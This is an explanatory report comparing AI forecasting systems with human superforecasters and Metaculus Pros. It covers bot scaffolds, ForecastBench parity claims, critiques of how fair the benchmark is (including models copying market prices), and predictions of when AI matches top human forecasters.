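Scaffolds began to account for differences in the bots' performance once most developers had adopted the strongest models, as 34 of 39 surveyed developers had by fall 2025. The best of Metaculus's standard simple bots dropped to 14th of 134 that season and to 18th of 173 the following spring. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, has a more elaborate scaffold. According to its developer, it runs several kinds of news search in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines repeated forecasts.

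Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat simple bots by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, while the best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing that lead by the monthly improvement gives a range of roughly six to twelve months. The calculation uses only the top five scaffolds, so it probably overstates what a typical one adds. But Alexander noted in July that the estimate was about nine months old, and that several people in the field thought it was now too low.

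It is less clear which parts of a scaffold matter. Prize winners in fall 2025 averaged about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for the others, and used more news sources. But successful developers may simply have put in more effort overall. In the spring survey, reported in *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, Metaculus tested 33 features and found that no single one had a statistically significant link with accuracy after correcting for the number of tests.

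Combining bots helps only when the bots are good. In summer 2026, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the team of the top ten. The larger team's score was close to what a team of the best bots scored in Q3 2024. A team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, so if ten strong bots forecast 90% and the other 264 forecast 60%, the team's forecast is 60%. Many bots also use the same few models and read similar news, so they are likely to share mistakes that a median can't remove.

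## Comparing AI with superforecasters on ForecastBench, and predicting the date of parity

ForecastBench is the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters rather than with Metaculus's Pros. It has many more questions than the Metaculus tournaments, but the superforecasters took part only in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have never answered the same questions as them.

### The benchmark and its human round

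Every two weeks the Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 questions, half market questions and half dataset questions. One market question from September 2025 asked whether the US would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. A dataset question from the same round asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-meter individual medley a month later.

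Karger and colleagues used 200 questions for the human round. Each superforecaster received 20 of them at random and had nine days to answer. Some answered extra questions, and on average eight superforecasters answered each question. The researchers also recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent an hour on 20 questions. The table gives the Brier scores of each group's median forecast and of the best AI model at the time.

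| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The superforecasters' overall lead over both the public and Claude was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Claude beat the public on dataset questions but lost to it on market questions, even though Claude's prompt included the market's forecast. The best model without market forecasts in its prompt scored 0.136 overall. Many market questions were still open, and the researchers scored those against the latest crowd forecast, so the market scores partly measure agreement with the crowd.

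### From a clear gap to a near tie

By October 2025 the best model was GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues compared both scores with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The superforecasters were 68% of the way from 0.25 to a perfect score of 0, and GPT-4.5 was 60% of the way. The public's median forecast, second on the leaderboard a year earlier, had dropped to 22nd.

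The models on the leaderboard had simple prompts and no access to news. That month the Institute invited outside teams to enter systems with any tools they liked, and two of these systems soon overtook all of the Institute's own models. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) reports that they trailed the superforecasters by 0.017. xAI gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 access to web search and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi AI used a more elaborate system that broke each question into sub-questions, searched for recent news and combined forecasts from several models.

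Some early reports of parity in spring 2026 relied on the Institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. On market questions, the superforecasters were still well ahead in April, with a Brier Index of 80.3 against 75.8 for the best AI system.

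That lead disappeared within three months. *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), a post by the company Lightning Rod, reported that the superforecasters were still first overall on July 6, with an index of 69.3. Lightning Rod's own model was fourth, with 67.7. On July 16 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had "likely reached parity."

The announcement relied on tests of whether the superforecasters were more accurate than each system. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would put the superforecasters at least that far ahead 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the last three results are weak support for parity, because luck would produce such a large human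 lead only about one time in six or seven.

The Institute also reported that AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and that Cassi had now passed them on market questions. It considered the market result more important, because language models are good at looking up data and calculating base rates, while market questions often require judgment about unusual events. It warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and that the scores could change as more questions resolve. It also cautioned that the evidence favored parity over an AI lead.

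By August 11, Cassi led on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6. The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. In November, Alexander was still citing the July announcement as his ForecastBench evidence.

### Whether the comparison is fair

In reply to the July announcement, Good Judgment objected that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. The old score is still a fair measure of what superforecasters could do in 2024, but AI developers have since had two years to study the question templates and data sources, which the superforecasters were seeing for the first time. The Institute plans to update the dataset questions, which should reduce this advantage.

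A more serious problem is that the human score comes from few questions, and testing more AI systems doesn't make it more precise. Dominus counts 521 resolved dataset questions and 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters. The two sets have equal weight in the overall score, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question.

The outcome of a single market question could reverse the ranking of Cassi and the superforecasters. Cassi's adjusted Brier score on market questions is 0.0047 better than theirs. Suppose the market probability of an event was 70%, the superforecasters gave it 56%, and it happened. Their squared error would be 0.104 worse than the market's. If the event hadn't happened, their error would have been 0.176 better than the market's. The swing between the two outcomes is 0.28, which averages to 0.0049 over 57 questions, slightly more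 than Cassi's lead.

About halfway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues moved the superforecasters into a group stage, where they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question. This partly answers Good Judgment's objection that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little. It was still much less teamwork than Good Judgment's clients pay for, since the company typically assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question.

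Neither superforecasters nor AI systems can revise their ForecastBench forecasts after the deadline, so the lack of updates doesn't favor either side. But it does mean that the benchmark doesn't measure how well forecasters respond to new information over weeks or months, which is a large part of a superforecaster's normal work.

The benchmark also includes questions that leave little room for judgment to make a difference. Good Judgment points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are much like dataset questions. Dominus found that on about half of the market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

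AI systems may do worse on questions that the parity claim doesn't cover. Karger and colleagues' original benchmark included questions about pairs of events, on which the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130 (lower is better), while the superforecasters would have scored 0.076 even if they had treated the two events as unrelated. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these.

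### Copying the market price

Each market question included the market price on the day the Institute created the question, ten days before forecasts were due. Bastani and colleagues found in October 2025 that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Half of its overall score came from questions on which it had added almost nothing to the market price, so the gap of 0.02 understated how far its own judgment lagged behind the superforecasters'.

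Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't mention copying market prices, and cited a Financial Times backtest in which an AI system only matched the markets on interest-rate decisions. Cassi's system does use market prices. If its forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

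The superforecasters also had the market price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The fair comparison is how much each group improved on that price. The table shows index scores on market questions from Dominus's August analysis.

| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The Institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
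| Copying the price that forecasters received | 70.9 |
| Copying the newer price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The Institute's own models would have scored better if they had submitted the price unchanged. Cassi scored higher than copying the price alone can explain, even if it had looked up the latest one.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Only Cassi and the superforecaster median came close to demonstrably beating it. The test used the newer, more accurate price from the due date, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price that forecasters received. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the older price. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than copying the older price would have.

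With so many entries, some may score well by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to the Institute's survey on when AI would beat the benchmark, who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." In Dominus's analysis, about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would appear to beat it by luck in an ordinary significance test. Two did, Cassi and the superforecasters, and neither result remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

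Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi don't need the correction, because others had singled them out weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute named because it was already leading, probably on many of the same questions. Cassi's performance on new questions would be better evidence.

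Luck is less likely to explain the AI lead on dataset questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July. But all 17 were compared with the same human score, so the results aren't independent. If the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, every AI system now looks better than it should.

### Predicting the date

Karger and colleagues' first extrapolation gave an amount of computing power instead of a date. They estimated that a model trained with about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations would match the superforecasters, but the upper end of their 95% interval was almost 900 times the lower end.

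In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues used a linear trend over time. They estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year, so a gap of 0.02 would close in:

0.02 / 0.016 = 1.25 years

Counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 gives a parity date of May 2026, and counting from October gives January 2027. The Institute's published date of November 2026 is between the two because the Institute fitted a line to a series of models. The Institute updated its estimates in January 2026, but the overall date stayed the same.

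| | Predicted in October 2025 (95% interval) | Updated in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset questions | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | June 2026 | AI matched the superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market questions | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | August 2026 | An AI system moved ahead on June 29, 2026 |
| Overall | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | No significant difference from several systems in July 2026 |

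The overall date is later than both of the others, even though the overall score is the average of the dataset and market scores, probably because different models led on different kinds of question. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions. Suppose one model matches the superforecasters on dataset questions but trails by 0.02 on market questions, and another does the reverse. AI has then reached parity on both kinds of question, but each model still trails by 0.01 overall.

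The January estimates for the two kinds of question were accurate to within about two months. The October estimates were partly lucky, because Bastani and colleagues extrapolated from models with simple prompts, while the systems that closed the gap used search and combined many forecasts.

Whether the overall prediction was right depends on the definition of parity. The trend line predicts when an AI system's score will equal the superforecasters', which had not happened overall by July 6. The July announcement required only that the difference not be statistically significant, which is an easier standard to meet, especially with a small human sample. De Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, also understands the Institute's claim this way. By the easier standard, parity came about four months earlier than predicted, but well within the predicted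 interval.

The Institute offered its October estimate as evidence in a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who said AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who said one to two. Cowen was much closer, at least for the short-term yes-or-no questions that researchers have tested. Wilson's near ties between bots and Pros in 2026 also support his estimate.

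Most people in the Institute's February 2026 survey expected a longer wait. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. These dates are for AI surpassing the superforecasters, so a statistical tie in 2026 doesn't prove them wrong. Still, so little of the gap was left five months after the survey that the experts' and the public's dates seem too late. Many respondents who gave early dates also said that beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much, for some of the same reasons that Good Judgment gives.

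The Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* used a different human benchmark, the Metaculus Community Prediction, and allowed any scaffold. In October 2025 traders gave AI a 47% chance of beating that benchmark. The market could also resolve without a test. If no AI succeeded and no negative result appeared in the last quarter of the year, it would resolve to its creator's own estimate of the chance that four months of one engineer's work could make an existing AI beat the community's average Brier score on all of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions.

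Predictions that AI will clearly surpass humans are harder to satisfy. *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of dated predictions, includes a question on whether AI would "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Beating unaided superforecasters would count as a yes. ForecastBench has not shown a significant AI lead over superforecasters, and many of its questions aren't about geopolitics.

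The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting, particularly humans working in teams. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their argument that much of the remaining error comes from unforeseeable chance events, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. The near ties of 2026 are consistent with that view, but also with AI being on course to overtake the best humans. Alexander expects the answer to be clear by mid-2028.
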